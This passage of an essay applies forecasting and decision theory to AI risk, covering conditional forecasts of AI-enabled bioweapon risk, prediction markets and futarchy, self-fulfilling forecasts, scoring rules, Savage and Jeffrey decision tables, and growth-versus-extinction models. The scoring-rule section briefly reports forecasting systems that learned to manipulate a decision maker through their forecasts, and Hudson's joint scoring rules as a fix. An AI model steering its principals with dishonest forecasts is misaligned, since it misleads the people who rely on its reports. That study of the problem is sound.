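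To estimate the effect of safeguards, the researchers first asked the experts to assume that AI had enabled a given share of non-experts to make a living influenza virus. If half of all non-experts could do it, the median forecast was 1.25%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The experts were then asked to assume also that AI companies kept their models closed and prevented users from getting round the safety rules, and that the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. With both safeguards in place, the median fell to 0.4%.

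The capability was the same in both cases, so a forecaster had no reason to think, "If governments have done all this, AI must be very dangerous." The minister could likewise compare pausing with not pausing once she had read the test report. The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% is therefore better evidence of the effect of safeguards than the fall from 22% to 9% is of the effect of a pause. It may still overstate the safeguards' effect, because countries that screen DNA orders probably take other precautions against epidemics too.

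The first condition soon came true. Most participants thought no model would match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025. An expert who stood by her answers should then have raised her forecast from 0.3% to 1.5%. But she might reasonably have wondered whether the test was easier than she had assumed, in which case passing it would be less alarming.

Later evidence gave some support to that doubt. In mid-2025, Active Site ran a randomised trial of how much language models improved people's laboratory skills. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a large outbreak in 2028. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also reports that they would expect an outbreak to be twice as likely if a future trial found that models made people five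 times as successful. This conditional forecast should be read evidentially, because the trial would reveal the danger without causing it.

### Markets that refund trades

Survey researchers can at least explain what they mean by "if", but in a conditional prediction market, the rules for paying traders give it the evidential reading.

Suppose the minister wants traders' advice on whether to pause AI development. Nobody could collect a prize after human extinction, so let the adviser's figures now stand for the risk of a serious accident that leaves the traders alive. The market works as follows:

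1. She opens two markets. In both, a contract pays $1 if there is a serious accident by a certain date.
2. People trade the contracts, and the price in each market settles.
3. The government either pauses or doesn't. If it pauses, the organisers cancel every trade in the "no pause" market and return the money. If it doesn't, they cancel the "pause" market.
4. On the final date, holders of contracts in the surviving market get $1 each if an accident has happened and nothing if it hasn't.

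A trader in the "pause" market breaks even whenever there is no pause. Her expected profit on each contract is therefore

P(pause) × (P(accident | pause) − price),

which is zero when the price equals P(accident | pause). Traders who share the adviser's beliefs will pay 26 cents in the "pause" market and 19 cents in the other. A minister who simply chose the lower price would decide against a pause that would have cut the risk by 11.5 percentage points.

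In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed using such markets to guide decisions, a form of government he calls "futarchy". *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 forum post by Anders_H, argued that these markets could lead a society to a wrong decision. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight repeated the criticism in 2025 in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. For example, Tesla's shares could trade lower on the condition that the board dismisses Elon Musk even if traders think dismissing him would help the company, because they fear that a board hostile enough to do it would harm Tesla in other ways.

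Letting the market make the decision would stop the decider's private reasons from mattering, but prices can still favour the worse option. Dynomight gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it is always heads. The organisers will toss whichever coin has the higher price and pay $1 for heads. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should be willing to pay more for B. If someone discovers that B always lands heads, she'll win. If someone discovers that it always lands tails, its price will collapse, A will be tossed instead, and she'll get her money back.

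Dynomight proves that no payment rule can make everyone bid their true beliefs as long as the market cancels all trades below some price. A trader's beliefs about the cancelled cases cannot affect what she earns, so two traders who disagree only about those cases will bid the same amount, even if one thinks heads is much more likely overall than the other does.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that the coin prices are misleading but blames the order of events. Traders set a price, then new information arrives, and then someone decides. If no new information can arrive between the last trade and the decision, B's price should fall to 59 cents and the market will choose A. In a trial of the game organised by Bolton Bailey, people at first bid B far above A. The organisers revealed the truth about B a day before the market closed, and Dynomight accepted that the closing prices were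 right.

But Dynomight also described a version in which they might not be. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and an equal chance that everyone learns the truth about B. The two are equally likely to come first. If U is the price of B, a trader breaks even when

0.5 × (0.59 − U) + 0.5 × 0.59 × (1 − U) = 0,

so U is about 74 cents. The first term covers a market that closes without news, and the second covers news that B always lands heads. (News of tails brings a refund.) B stays above A's 60 cents, so if the market closes first, the organisers toss the worse coin. By the same calculation B would win even if its chance of being heads were only 43%.

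Hanson would open a new market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option. He would also announce the timing of decisions in advance and let people with inside information trade. In the minister's case, traders would then see the test report before the final prices formed. After an alarming report, they would pay 26 cents for "pause" and 44 cents for "no pause", and the option with the cheaper contract would be the right choice.

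That is a good answer where the information can be public, but an AI company's test results are often secret, and a government may not want to publish a report that explains how to make a weapon. The decider may also have hidden motives, which her choice then reveals. When Dynomight asked whether prices would converge on the interventional probability, Hanson answered only that they would converge on whichever conditional was most profitable for traders. Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, as long as people treat the prices like observational statistics, where correlation may not mean causation.

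### Choosing at random

Both sides accept the remedy of making some decisions at random. The minister could announce a 2% chance that she will decide about the pause by tossing a coin, and that trades will stand only if she tosses it. The result of a coin toss isn't evidence about how dangerous AI is, so the two readings give the same probabilities. The prices become 16 cents for a pause and 27.5 cents for no pause, which are the figures she needs.

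This adds little risk, because she will make the wrong choice by chance only 1% of the time, which adds 0.01 × 11.5 = 0.115 percentage points. But traders will get their money back 98% of the time and may not study the question for so small a chance of profit. The organisers can make the prizes 50 times as large to compensate. Yiling Chen and colleagues proved in 2011 that decision markets of this type reward honesty only if the decider might take any of the options, and that the smaller the chance she gives an option, the more she may have to pay out.

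The bigger difficulty comes when the stakes are high. Suppose the minister has read an alarming report, the coin lands on "no pause", and following it would mean a 44% risk instead of 26%. Few people would want her to follow it. If traders expect her to ignore the coin whenever the report points the other way, then trades on "no pause" will stand only after a reassuring report and trades on "pause" only after an alarming one. The prices will go back to 19 and 26 cents, the same as without the lottery.

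Random choice is much easier to defend when the stakes are low and the decision comes up often. A regulator with 200 AI models to examine and enough staff for 100 could choose by lot which to inspect first, without leaving anyone worse off on average. The results would show what effects inspections have and which forecasters had predicted them well. They wouldn't show the effects of a worldwide pause, which would leave no unpaused group for comparison.

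### Forecasts that change their own outcome

So far, a forecast has mattered because someone might choose the wrong policy after reading it. Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong. Suppose an institute publishes a probability p of a serious AI accident next year. Companies and governments take more precautions when p is higher, so the true risk becomes 0.30 − 0.5p.

If the institute published nothing, the risk would be 30%. But if it publishes 30%, people take precautions and the risk falls to 15%. If it then corrects its forecast to 15%, they relax, and the risk rises to 22.5%.

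| Published forecast | True risk after publication |
|---|---|
| 30% | 15% |
| 15% | 22.5% |
| 22.5% | 18.8% |
| 18.8% | 20.6% |
| 20.6% | 19.7% |

The error changes direction and halves at each step, so the forecasts approach 20%. This is the only forecast that matches the risk resulting from it. Setting the two equal gives p = 0.30 − 0.5p, so 1.5p = 0.30 and p = 0.20. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

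In 1954 two papers showed that a fixed point, a forecast that stays correct after people react to it, exists under quite general conditions. Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which might draw voters to the likely winner or to the underdog. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani studied economic predictions, such as a published price forecast that leads producers to change their plans. The only important requirement is that the outcome respond continuously to the forecast, without jumps. For a single probability the proof is short. The true risk can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%, so as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the two must be equal at some point.

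The theorem guarantees that an accurate public forecast exists, but the forecaster has to know how people will react in order to find it. If the institute thought the reaction would lower the risk by 0.2p, when it actually lowers it by 0.5p, it would publish 25% and the true risk would be 17.5%. Correcting old forecasts can also fail. If the risk is 0.50 − 1.5p, the accurate forecast is still 20%, but an institute that starts at 30% and then always publishes the risk that its last forecast produced will jump to 5% and then to 42.5%. Moving only halfway to that risk each time would work better, taking the forecast from 30% to 17.5%, 20.6% and 19.8%.

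There can also be several fixed points. Suppose the institute forecasts whether the five laboratories will all keep a joint safety agreement. None of them wants to be careful alone, so each will keep the agreement only if success looks likely enough. If the forecast is 60% or less, the true chance is 5%. Between 60% and 80% the true chance rises steadily, and from 80% upwards it is 90%. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would then both match the true chance. So would a forecast of about 77%, but a small error there would grow with each correction. If the institute published 75%, the true chance would be about 69%. Publishing 69% instead would lower the true chance to 42%, and publishing 42% would lower it to 5%.

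The institute can't choose between forecasts of 5% and 90% by asking which is more accurate. Its choice would in practice decide whether the agreement succeeds, and it should at least tell the laboratories that either forecast would be correct.

Sometimes no forecast is accurate once the person it describes has seen it. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes a contrary man, Bob, who doesn't do something if he sees a forecast that he is at least 50% likely to do it, and does it if he sees a lower figure. A machine can predict him with 99% accuracy as long as he can't see its predictions. Simon's theorem doesn't apply to Bob, because his behaviour changes abruptly at 50%.

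A reasonable person can have the same effect. Suppose the laboratory head, whose model carries a 10% risk if she releases it and 4% if she delays, decides to delay if the institute publishes an overall risk of 7% or more. If it publishes 8.2%, she delays and the risk is 4%. If it publishes 4%, she releases the model and the risk is 10%, so no number it publishes will match the resulting risk. But the institute can give a sensible forecast if it doesn't know her threshold. If it thinks all thresholds between 5% and 9% are equally likely, a forecast of 7% gives her an even chance of delaying, which makes the average risk 7%.

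The institute could also publish just the 10% and the 4%. Those figures may change what she does, but they remain true whichever option she takes.

### Paying forecasters for accuracy

To encourage honest forecasts, organisers often use a scoring rule. A common one, the Brier score, penalises a forecaster by the squared difference between her probability and what happens, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If she thinks the chance is q and can't influence it, her expected penalty for saying p is

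q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p²,

and the best she can do is say q. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper.

The rule loses the property when q depends on p. Substituting 0.30 − 0.5p for q gives an expected penalty of 0.30 − 1.1p + 2p². This is lowest at p = 27.5%, where it is 0.149, compared with 0.16 for the accurate forecast of 20%. After a forecast of 27.5% the true risk is only 16.25%, so the forecaster earns more by exaggerating. Her forecast is less accurate, but it frightens people into reducing the risk of an accident, and unlikely events are easier to predict.

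The bad incentive happens to make the world safer in this example, but it makes the world more dangerous in the case of the five laboratories. Forecasts of 5% and 90% are both accurate there, but the expected penalty is 0.0475 for the first and 0.09 for the second. A forecaster who cares only about her score will therefore predict that the agreement fails, which will cause it to fail.

Machine-learning researchers face this problem when a model's predictions change the data it learns from. A bank that predicts a borrower will default may charge him more interest, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) distinguished a stable prediction, which no other prediction would beat on the data it produces, from an optimal one, which has the lowest error when each prediction is scored on the data it would itself produce. In the accident example,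 the stable prediction is 20% and the optimal one is 27.5%. They also proved that repeatedly retraining a model on new data leads to a stable prediction if the data respond weakly enough to the predictions. For a single probability scored by squared error, the risk must change by less than one percentage point for each point of change in the forecast. This is why the institute's corrections settled with a slope of 0.5 but not with 1.5.

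In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues found that the forecast with the best expected score is generally not a fixed point, meaning a forecast that the forecaster would still believe after publishing it. In simulations, the error was often greater than 5–10%. For yes-or-no questions, if the forecast has only a limited effect on the outcome, some scoring rules bring the best forecast arbitrarily close to a fixed point. No scoring rule can do this when there are more than two possible outcomes.

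This solution has practical drawbacks. In the accident example, one such rule gives the forecaster e^(50p) × (51 − 50p) points if there is an accident and e^(50p) × (1 − 50p) if there isn't. Her best forecast under this rule is 19.3%, close to the accurate 20%. But her reward for correctly forecasting an accident is more than 10,000 times as large at 40% as at 20%, so hardly anyone would offer real money on those terms.

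Conditional forecasts also tempt advisers to lie, because nobody can score a forecast about an option that the decider rejects. Suppose an adviser thinks a serious accident is 50% likely under plan X and 90% likely under plan Y. Plan Y is worse, but its outcome is easier to predict, so an honest forecast has an expected Brier penalty of 0.09 under Y and 0.25 under X. He can tell the minister the truth about Y and say that X carries a 95% risk. She then chooses Y because it looks safer, and his false forecast about X is never scored.

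Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, proposes making advisers compete by rewarding each for how much he outperforms the others. An easy prediction then helps all of them equally, so nobody gains by steering the minister towards Y. Suppose there are two advisers and she acts on the more favourable report about each plan. If the first says 95% for X, the second can say 50%. She chooses X, and the second adviser expects a penalty of 0.25 against his rival's 0.45. Hudson proves that such competition lets the decision maker identify and take the option she prefers. In experiments with a toy problem, it also removed manipulative behaviour that the forecasting systems had already learned.

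This works only if the advisers know roughly the same things. If the first has studied plan Y for years and the second has only read a summary, the first can expect to win whenever the minister chooses Y, so he again has a reason to steer her towards it.

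## Setting up a decision when the choice changes the odds

A laboratory head can have accurate forecasts and still choose badly if she puts them into the wrong kind of table. The usual decision table comes from Leonard Savage's 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*, and it works only if the choice doesn't change the odds. Her choice changes them, because the risk of catastrophe is 10% if she releases the model and 4% if she delays.

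### Savage's table

Savage divided a decision into acts, states and outcomes. An act is something the decider can do, a state is a way the world might be that she can't control, and an outcome is what she gets from an act in a given state. In *Decision Theory*, Titelbaum gives the example of someone who thinks rain is 30% likely and is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The numbers in the table are utilities.

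| | Rain (30%) | Dry (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 0 | −1 |
| Leave it | −10 | 0 |

Savage scores each act by its expected utility, using the probabilities of the columns. Taking the umbrella scores −0.7 and leaving it scores −3.

Savage uses the same probability for both rows of a column. This works here because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. In general, the method requires act–state independence, meaning that the probability of each state must be the same whichever option the decider takes.

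Savage's rule implies the dominance principle, that a person should prefer one act to another if the first has a better outcome in every state. She can apply this principle without knowing any probabilities.

Now suppose the head uses "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" as her states. Suppose also that she has new utilities, in which a delay subtracts 5 units whatever else happens.

| | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
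|---|---|---|
| Release | 10 | −1000 |
| Delay | 5 | −1005 |

Release is 5 units better in each column, so by dominance she should release the model. Putting a probability on each column doesn't help, since release stays 5 units ahead whatever single risk she uses for both rows. But if she gives each row its own risk, the result is very different:

Release: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1000 = −91

Delay: 0.96 × 5 − 0.04 × 1005 = −35.4

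The dominance argument compares the two acts within a column and leaves out that delaying makes the better column more likely. If r is the risk after release and d is the risk after delay, release scores higher by 5 − 1010 × (r − d). With these utilities, she should release the model only if delaying would cut the risk by less than about half a percentage point.

Titelbaum takes a more everyday version from the philosopher Paul Weirich. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he doesn't study.

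Savage knew about this limit and required independence. His theory also needs it because it relies on a "sure-thing principle", by which changing an outcome that two acts share in some state should never change which act a person prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that this is reasonable only if the states are independent of the acts. For example, a manager might face the head's risks but care only about his pay. After an accident he gets 5 if he released the model and 0 if he delayed, and without an accident he gets the same bonus either way. If the bonus is 5, release is worth 5 to him and delay 4.8. If the bonus is 10, release is worth 9.5 and delay 9.6. Raising the bonus sensibly changes his preference, because he is more likely to get it if he delays.

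### Jeffrey's disarmament example

Richard Jeffrey made the same point in 1965 with an example about nuclear weapons. A country is deciding whether to arm, and knows that its rival will make the same choice. War is worse if both have nuclear weapons, and so is peace, because there can be nuclear accidents. Titelbaum gives these utilities and the probabilities that a believer in deterrence might hold.

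| | War | Peace | Probability of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | −100 | 0 | 10% |
| Disarm | −50 | 50 | 80% |

Disarming is 50 units better in each column, so by dominance the country should disarm. For someone who believes in deterrence, however, arming has an expected value of 0.1 × (−100) = −10, and disarming has an expected value of 0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × 50 = −30.

On these utilities, arming is better only if it lowers the probability of war by more than 50 percentage points. An opponent of deterrence can deny that it does, so this isn't an argument for nuclear weapons. But the opponent has to argue about how likely war is with and without arming. The two sides disagree about that question, and the dominance argument skips it.

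### Three ways to repair the table

Jeffrey himself kept the columns and changed the weights. He multiplied each utility by the probability of the state *given the act*, and the head got −91 and −35.4 this way. According to *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990), Jeffrey wanted to handle dependent states without using causal concepts. He treated acts, states and outcomes as propositions and gave each one a probability. If the head is 70% likely to release the model, his theory also gives a value to the news that she has decided, even if her choice is not revealed: 0.7 × (−91) + 0.3 × (−35.4) = −74.3.

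Causal decision theorists keep Savage's single set of weights but define the states differently. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the idea that someone weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if she performed each act. A state can then be a complete answer to that question, covering all her acts. David Lewis called such a state a dependency hypothesis, because it specifies how the things she cares about depend on what she does.

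| | Safe either way (90%) | Catastrophe only after release (6%) | Catastrophe either way (4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 10 | −1000 | −1000 |
| Delay | 5 | 5 | −1005 |

Release: 0.9 × 10 − 0.06 × 1000 − 0.04 × 1000 = −91

Delay: 0.9 × 5 + 0.06 × 5 − 0.04 × 1005 = −35.4

The head can decide whether to release the model but not what a release would lead to, so the same probabilities now apply to both rows. Dominance no longer settles the choice, because delay is better by 1,005 units in the middle column. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar fix for a smoker deciding whether to quit. Because smoking affects her lifespan, the state has to be something else, such as her body's tendency to react to smoke.

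The table leaves out a fourth state, in which a catastrophe happens only after delay, perhaps because a careless rival gets ahead. If the head gives that state a 2% probability, the other three must become 88%, 8% and 2% to keep her overall risks at 10% and 4%. Nobody could check this split, since nobody will see what happens after both acts, but it doesn't change either expected value.

A harder problem is that there may be no fact about what a release would lead to. If the outcome depends on pure chance, one could argue that "a release would cause a catastrophe" and "a release would not cause a catastrophe" are both false. A formula that weights outcomes by the probability of such statements would then give both outcomes of release a weight of zero, so release would score 0 and look better than a delay, which scores −35.4. One solution is to let the states specify chances. With a single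 state in which release has a 10% chance of catastrophe and delay a 4% chance, the scores are again −91 for release and −35.4 for delay.

Levi preferred a third approach, shared with the decision theorist Peter Fishburn. Like Jeffrey's, it uses the probability of each consequence given the option, but it gives the options themselves no probabilities, in keeping with Spohn's rule. The head again gets −91 and −35.4. Without probabilities for her options, though, she can't calculate a figure for the news that she has made up her mind or an overall probability of catastrophe. Levi treats Savage's theory as the special case in which the states are independent of the acts.

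### When the repairs disagree

The head gets the same answer from all three because she has already read the test results, so she learns nothing more about the model from her choice. Joyce (2009) points out that acts usually indicate outcomes only to the extent that they cause them, and in those cases which theory a person uses often makes no difference.

An act can be evidence for an outcome without helping to cause it when the act is a symptom of something the decider can't change, as in Newcomb's problem. Titelbaum's everyday example is a man at a bar who wants a third appletini. People with addictive personalities are more likely to order one, and also more likely to become smokers, which he dreads. He values the drink at 1 unit and becoming a smoker at −100. Suppose he thinks he is 30% likely to become a smoker if he orders the drink and 20% likely if he doesn't, entirely because of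 what ordering would reveal about his personality.

By Jeffrey's method, ordering the drink scores 0.3 × (−99) + 0.7 × 1 = −29 and not ordering it scores −20, so he should not order it. A causal theorist would use the same probability of smoking in both rows and tell him to order the drink.

The two theories therefore disagree about whether "smoker" and "non-smoker" are acceptable columns. Jeffrey counts a state as independent of an act if its probability given the act is the same as before. Dorst reports in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* that Gibbard and Harper count a state as independent of a choice if it would hold after one act exactly when it would hold after the other. The drinker's table fails Jeffrey's test but passes Gibbard and Harper's. The head's original table, with "catastrophe" as a column, fails both.

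Levi's method gives the drinker the same scores as Jeffrey's does, provided he didn't need a credence about his own choice to work out the 30% and the 20%.

Causal theorists use several formulas, but Lewis argued that they are all more or less the same, and *Choice and Action*, a thesis that defends Jeffrey against the causal theorists, accepts his argument. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, shows that the causal and evidential figures also become equal once a person treats her own act as evidence. Before ordering, the drinker might think it 25% likely that he would become a smoker if he ordered. Once he has ordered, he should raise that to 30%, which is Jeffrey's figure.

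### What the new states cost

Savage hoped to work out people's beliefs from their preferences. Requiring states to be independent of acts makes this harder, because to build the table we must already know which states the person thinks her acts can't influence, and that is one of the beliefs we were trying to discover.

Savage's method also requires people to have preferences about every possible way of matching outcomes to states. Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, applies this requirement to states that each specify the outcome of every act, a way of defining states that Gibbard and Harper credited to Jeffrey. With two acts and two outcomes, there are four states and 16 ways of assigning an outcome to each state. Only four of these make sense. For the head, one of the other twelve would be an act that avoids catastrophe in the state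 "catastrophe either way". The simplest acts in Savage's theory, which have the same outcome in every state, are always nonsensical when states are defined this way.

Schipper considers three responses and finds that each limits what we can learn about beliefs from choices. We could keep only the states in which the decider's act makes a difference, but for the head that would discard 94% of the probability. We could keep the nonsensical acts, but it is unclear what choosing one would mean. Or we could keep all the states and only the four sensible acts, but then we couldn't learn from the head's choices how she divides the 94% between "safe either way" and "catastrophe either way". An observer who sees her delay can infer that she thinks delaying cuts the risk by more than half a percentage point, but not whether she thinks the remaining risk is 4% or 40%.

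Elliott, from whom Hájek borrowed the reply to Spohn, has identified another drawback. Savage proved that if a person's preferences follow certain rules, she maximises expected utility relative to exactly one set of probabilities for the states. Some philosophers use results of this kind, called representation theorems, to define credences in terms of preferences, or to argue that a rational person's credences must obey the laws of probability.

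Elliott objects that Savage's theorem gives probabilities only to states and groups of states, which leaves out much of what people have credences about. In the head's new table, "I will release the model" isn't a group of states, because she could release it in any of them. "There will be a catastrophe" isn't one either, because in the middle column that depends on what she does. So the table that helps her choose well can't include the overall probability of catastrophe, which is the number the reporter asked for.

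Elliott shows that the gap appears whenever even one state leaves a proposition open, so it doesn't depend on Savage's strict rule about independence. At least one state must leave the act open, or there would be nothing to decide. Supporters of the crowding-out thesis may welcome the gap, because they don't think a deliberating person has the missing credences. Elliott thinks a deliberating person does have them, and concludes that the theorem can't be a complete account of what credences are or of why they should obey the laws of probability.

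Jeffrey's theory allows these propositions. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a post on the Alignment Forum, prefers it to Savage's for that reason, and because it doesn't require preferences about impossible acts. The post counts it as an advantage that a person can assign probabilities to propositions about herself, which is what Levi objected to. But Jeffrey's theory has a drawback for anyone who wants to infer beliefs from preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same preferences can fit two sets of probabilities that disagree even about which of two things is more likely. Elliott adds that preferences about arbitrary propositions are harder to observe than choices between acts. We can watch the head choose a delay, but she can't choose whether the model was already harmless, so we can't learn from her choices how much she would like it to be harmless.

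### What counts as an option

The rows, which list the options, can also be wrong. *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) describes someone who finds a blueberry that, for all she knows, is a poisonous tutsan berry. If we list "eat a blueberry" as one of her options, the probability of poisoning given that option is almost zero, so it may come out best even if she is fairly sure the berry is poisonous. The option should instead be "eat this berry", because an option should include nothing that the decider is unsure of.

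The head would make the equivalent mistake if she listed "release the model safely" as an option. It would score close to 10 and beat everything else in the table. She can choose to release the model after certain tests, but whether the release is safe belongs in the probabilities.

The description of an option can also include too little. Schwarz imagines that you will get a reward if you close your eyes unintentionally and a punishment if you close them on purpose. You decide to keep them open, so if they close, it will probably be by accident. "Close my eyes" then has a high expected utility, but you would be foolish to choose it, because you would then be closing them on purpose.

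He proposes three conditions on the options. The person must be able to make a decision that would bring the option about, so "avoid catastrophe" is not an option for the head. The options must also cover everything she can do, so if she could release the model to a few hospitals, that needs a row. And no option may be just a vaguer version of another, so she shouldn't list both "release" and "release in March".

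It is hard to define options that meet these conditions without including anything she is unsure of. The head may not be sure that she can delay the release, because someone could steal the model and publish it. Suppose there is a 10% chance of this, and the risk of catastrophe would then be 10%, the same as after a release. Her option is really "order a delay", with a risk of 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 10% = 4.6% and a score of about −41.5. She might then worry that her staff won't receive the order, and redefine the option as "try to order a delay".

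Some philosophers treat inner acts such as trying or deciding as the true options, and others treat an option as a set of probabilities for different acts. Schwarz rejects both views and suggests adding "virtual" propositions that don't describe the act to the model, one for each decision the person can make. That may suit a general theory, but the head can reasonably treat signing the order as her option and use the probabilities to account for anything that might go wrong afterwards.

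### Signs of a broken table

Suppose a ministry is considering compulsory inspections of AI laboratories. Inspections cost 2 units, a serious accident costs 500, and an official estimates the chance of an accident at 5%.

| | Accident (5%) | No accident (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | −502 | −2 |
| Don't inspect | −500 | 0 |

Inspecting scores −27 and not inspecting −25. The ranking stays the same whatever probability of an accident the official puts at the top of the table, which is one sign that the table is set up wrong. Even at 50%, inspecting scores 2 units worse. A table like this makes every precaution look like a burden with no benefit. If inspections would in fact cut the risk to 3%, inspecting scores −17 and is the better choice.

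The column headings are another sign. Inspections are supposed to prevent accidents, so "Accident" can't be a state outside the ministry's influence. Headings about other people need the same care. A government may be repeating the mistake in the disarmament argument if it lists "rivals slow down" and "rivals race ahead" as fixed possibilities while deciding whether to slow down itself.

The ministry can check by asking the official whether he would change his 5% if he learned it had decided to inspect. If he would, it should ask whether he would still change it if the ministry had decided by drawing lots. If he would still change it, he thinks inspections affect the risk, and each row needs its own probability. If he wouldn't, he was only treating the decision as a sign of how worried the ministry is, and a causal theorist would keep 5% in both rows.

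A heading can also be usable as a state for one decision but not for another. The head can use "the model has a dangerous flaw" when deciding whether to release the model today, because releasing it won't create or remove the flaw. If she is deciding whether to spend six months looking for flaws and fixing them, she can't use "the model has a dangerous flaw when we release it", because that depends on what she decides.

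## Deciding how much catastrophe risk to accept

When each option has its own probability of catastrophe, the laboratory head can weigh a lower probability against what she must give up to get it. A delay reduces the risk from 10% to 4%, but she loses sales and patients wait longer for new drugs. Economists have studied trade-offs like this for half a century, mostly in relation to burglaries, accidents and illness.

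### Paying for better odds

*Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) distinguishes self-protection, which makes a loss less likely, from self-insurance, which makes it smaller. Delaying a dangerous model is self-protection, while stockpiling vaccines against an AI-designed virus is self-insurance. Only self-protection is available against the worst outcomes, such as human extinction, because nothing can make the loss smaller.

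Peter (2024), in *The economics of self-protection*, sets out the standard model. A person with wealth w might lose an amount ℓ. She chooses how much to spend on self-protection, e, so as to maximise

p(e) × u(w − e − ℓ) + (1 − p(e)) × u(w − e),

where u is utility and p(e), the probability of the loss, falls as e rises. Because the probability depends on what she does, the model doesn't need act–state independence.

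Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt showed in 1985 that cautious people may buy less self-protection than others. Peter gives the example of someone who has 200 and a 65% chance of losing 100, and who can pay 30 to cut that chance to 35%. On average she ends up with 135 either way. But if she pays and the loss still happens, she has 70 left instead of 100, so a person who dreads ending up with very little may decline. A laboratory that delays its work to make an ordinary accident less likely has the same problem, because the delay leaves it less money for compensation if the accident still happens. This doesn't justify spending less on preventing extinction, because the money already spent can't make that outcome worse.

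### How much a delay may cost

Let L be what a catastrophe would destroy, measured as the gap in utility between a release that goes well and a catastrophe. Let k be the cost of the delay. On average, release loses 10% of L, and delay loses k plus 4% of L. Delay is therefore better when

k < (10% − 4%) × L = 6% of L.

On the head's original utilities, a successful release is worth 10 and a catastrophe −100, so L is 110 and the threshold is 6.6. The delay costs her 3, so she should delay. (Strictly, those utilities assume that a catastrophe also cancels the cost of the delay, since nobody is left to miss the sales. She then pays only 96% of the time, and the threshold rises to 6.25% of L.)

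The difference between the two risks matters more than their level. Risks of 50% and 44% would be far more frightening, but the threshold would still be 6% before the correction for cancelled costs. With risks of 10% and 9%, it would be 1%. The level affects the threshold only through that correction, which would raise it from 6% to 10.7% in the first case.

Suppose the head is unsure of her figures and puts the risk at 5–20% for release and 2–8% for delay. The overlap between these ranges doesn't show whether delay could be the riskier option. If both risks depend on the same hidden flaw, a low figure for one goes with a low figure for the other, and delay lowers the risk by 3 to 12 percentage points. If a careless rival might use the delay to get ahead, the true figures could be 5% for release and 8% for delay, in which case delay would raise the risk by 3 points. She should therefore estimate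 the difference directly instead of subtracting one range from the other.

If she has to choose now, only the average difference counts. A delay that is equally likely to cut the risk by 6 points or not at all is worth up to 3% of L. If she can learn more first, the spread matters too. Suppose the delay costs 7% of L and is equally likely to cut the risk by 2 points or 10. The average is 6, so she should release the model. But if she could find out from a quick test which figure is right, she would delay in the 10-point case and gain 3% of L. That case has a 50% chance, so the test is worth 1.5% of L.

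### Planning for an unlikely scenario

The head's 10% and 4% may be averages over very different possibilities, such as these:

| Scenario | Probability | Risk if she releases | Risk if she delays | Points saved overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is harmless | 87% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| It has a flaw that more testing would probably fix | 10% | 70% | 10% | 6 |
| It has a flaw that nobody can fix | 3% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

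All six points come from the fixable flaw. The head can reasonably spend most of her planning on it, even though she is 90% sure the model has no such flaw. She decides where effort is worthwhile by multiplying the probability of each scenario by how much her action would change the outcome there. Losing card players do something similar when they play for the one card that could still save them.

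However, if she acts as though the model certainly has a fixable flaw, when the chance is only 10%, delay will seem to cut the risk by 60 points and she will overvalue the delay tenfold. Delay has drawbacks in all three scenarios but helps in only one. A planner who assumes three independent things that are each 10% likely is preparing for a world with a probability of one in a thousand.

She also shouldn't completely ignore the most likely scenario. If the "harmless" model actually carried a 2% risk that a delay would remove, this would add another 1.7 percentage points.

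### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept to get richer. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to use the AI and, if people survive, they keep the resulting standard of living permanently.

Let g be the growth rate, δ the yearly risk, and v the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Another year of AI raises all future consumption by a share g, and carries a probability δ of losing a future in which each year is worth v times its consumption. Society should carry on while δ × v is less than g, and stop when

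v = g / δ.

American estimates value a year of life at roughly $250,000, and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is now about 6. With g at 10% and δ at 1%, society should stop when v reaches 10. As people get richer, v rises because extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more.

How fast v rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. Then v doesn't reach 10 until consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a 33% risk of extinction. At γ = 2, society should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should stop when v is 5, but v is already higher than that, so society should never start. Jones says he made up the 1% and the 2%.

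His second model has a single, immediate risk. Using AI is worthwhile if (1 − δ) × U(AI) is greater than U(no AI), where U is society's total future utility, so the highest acceptable risk is

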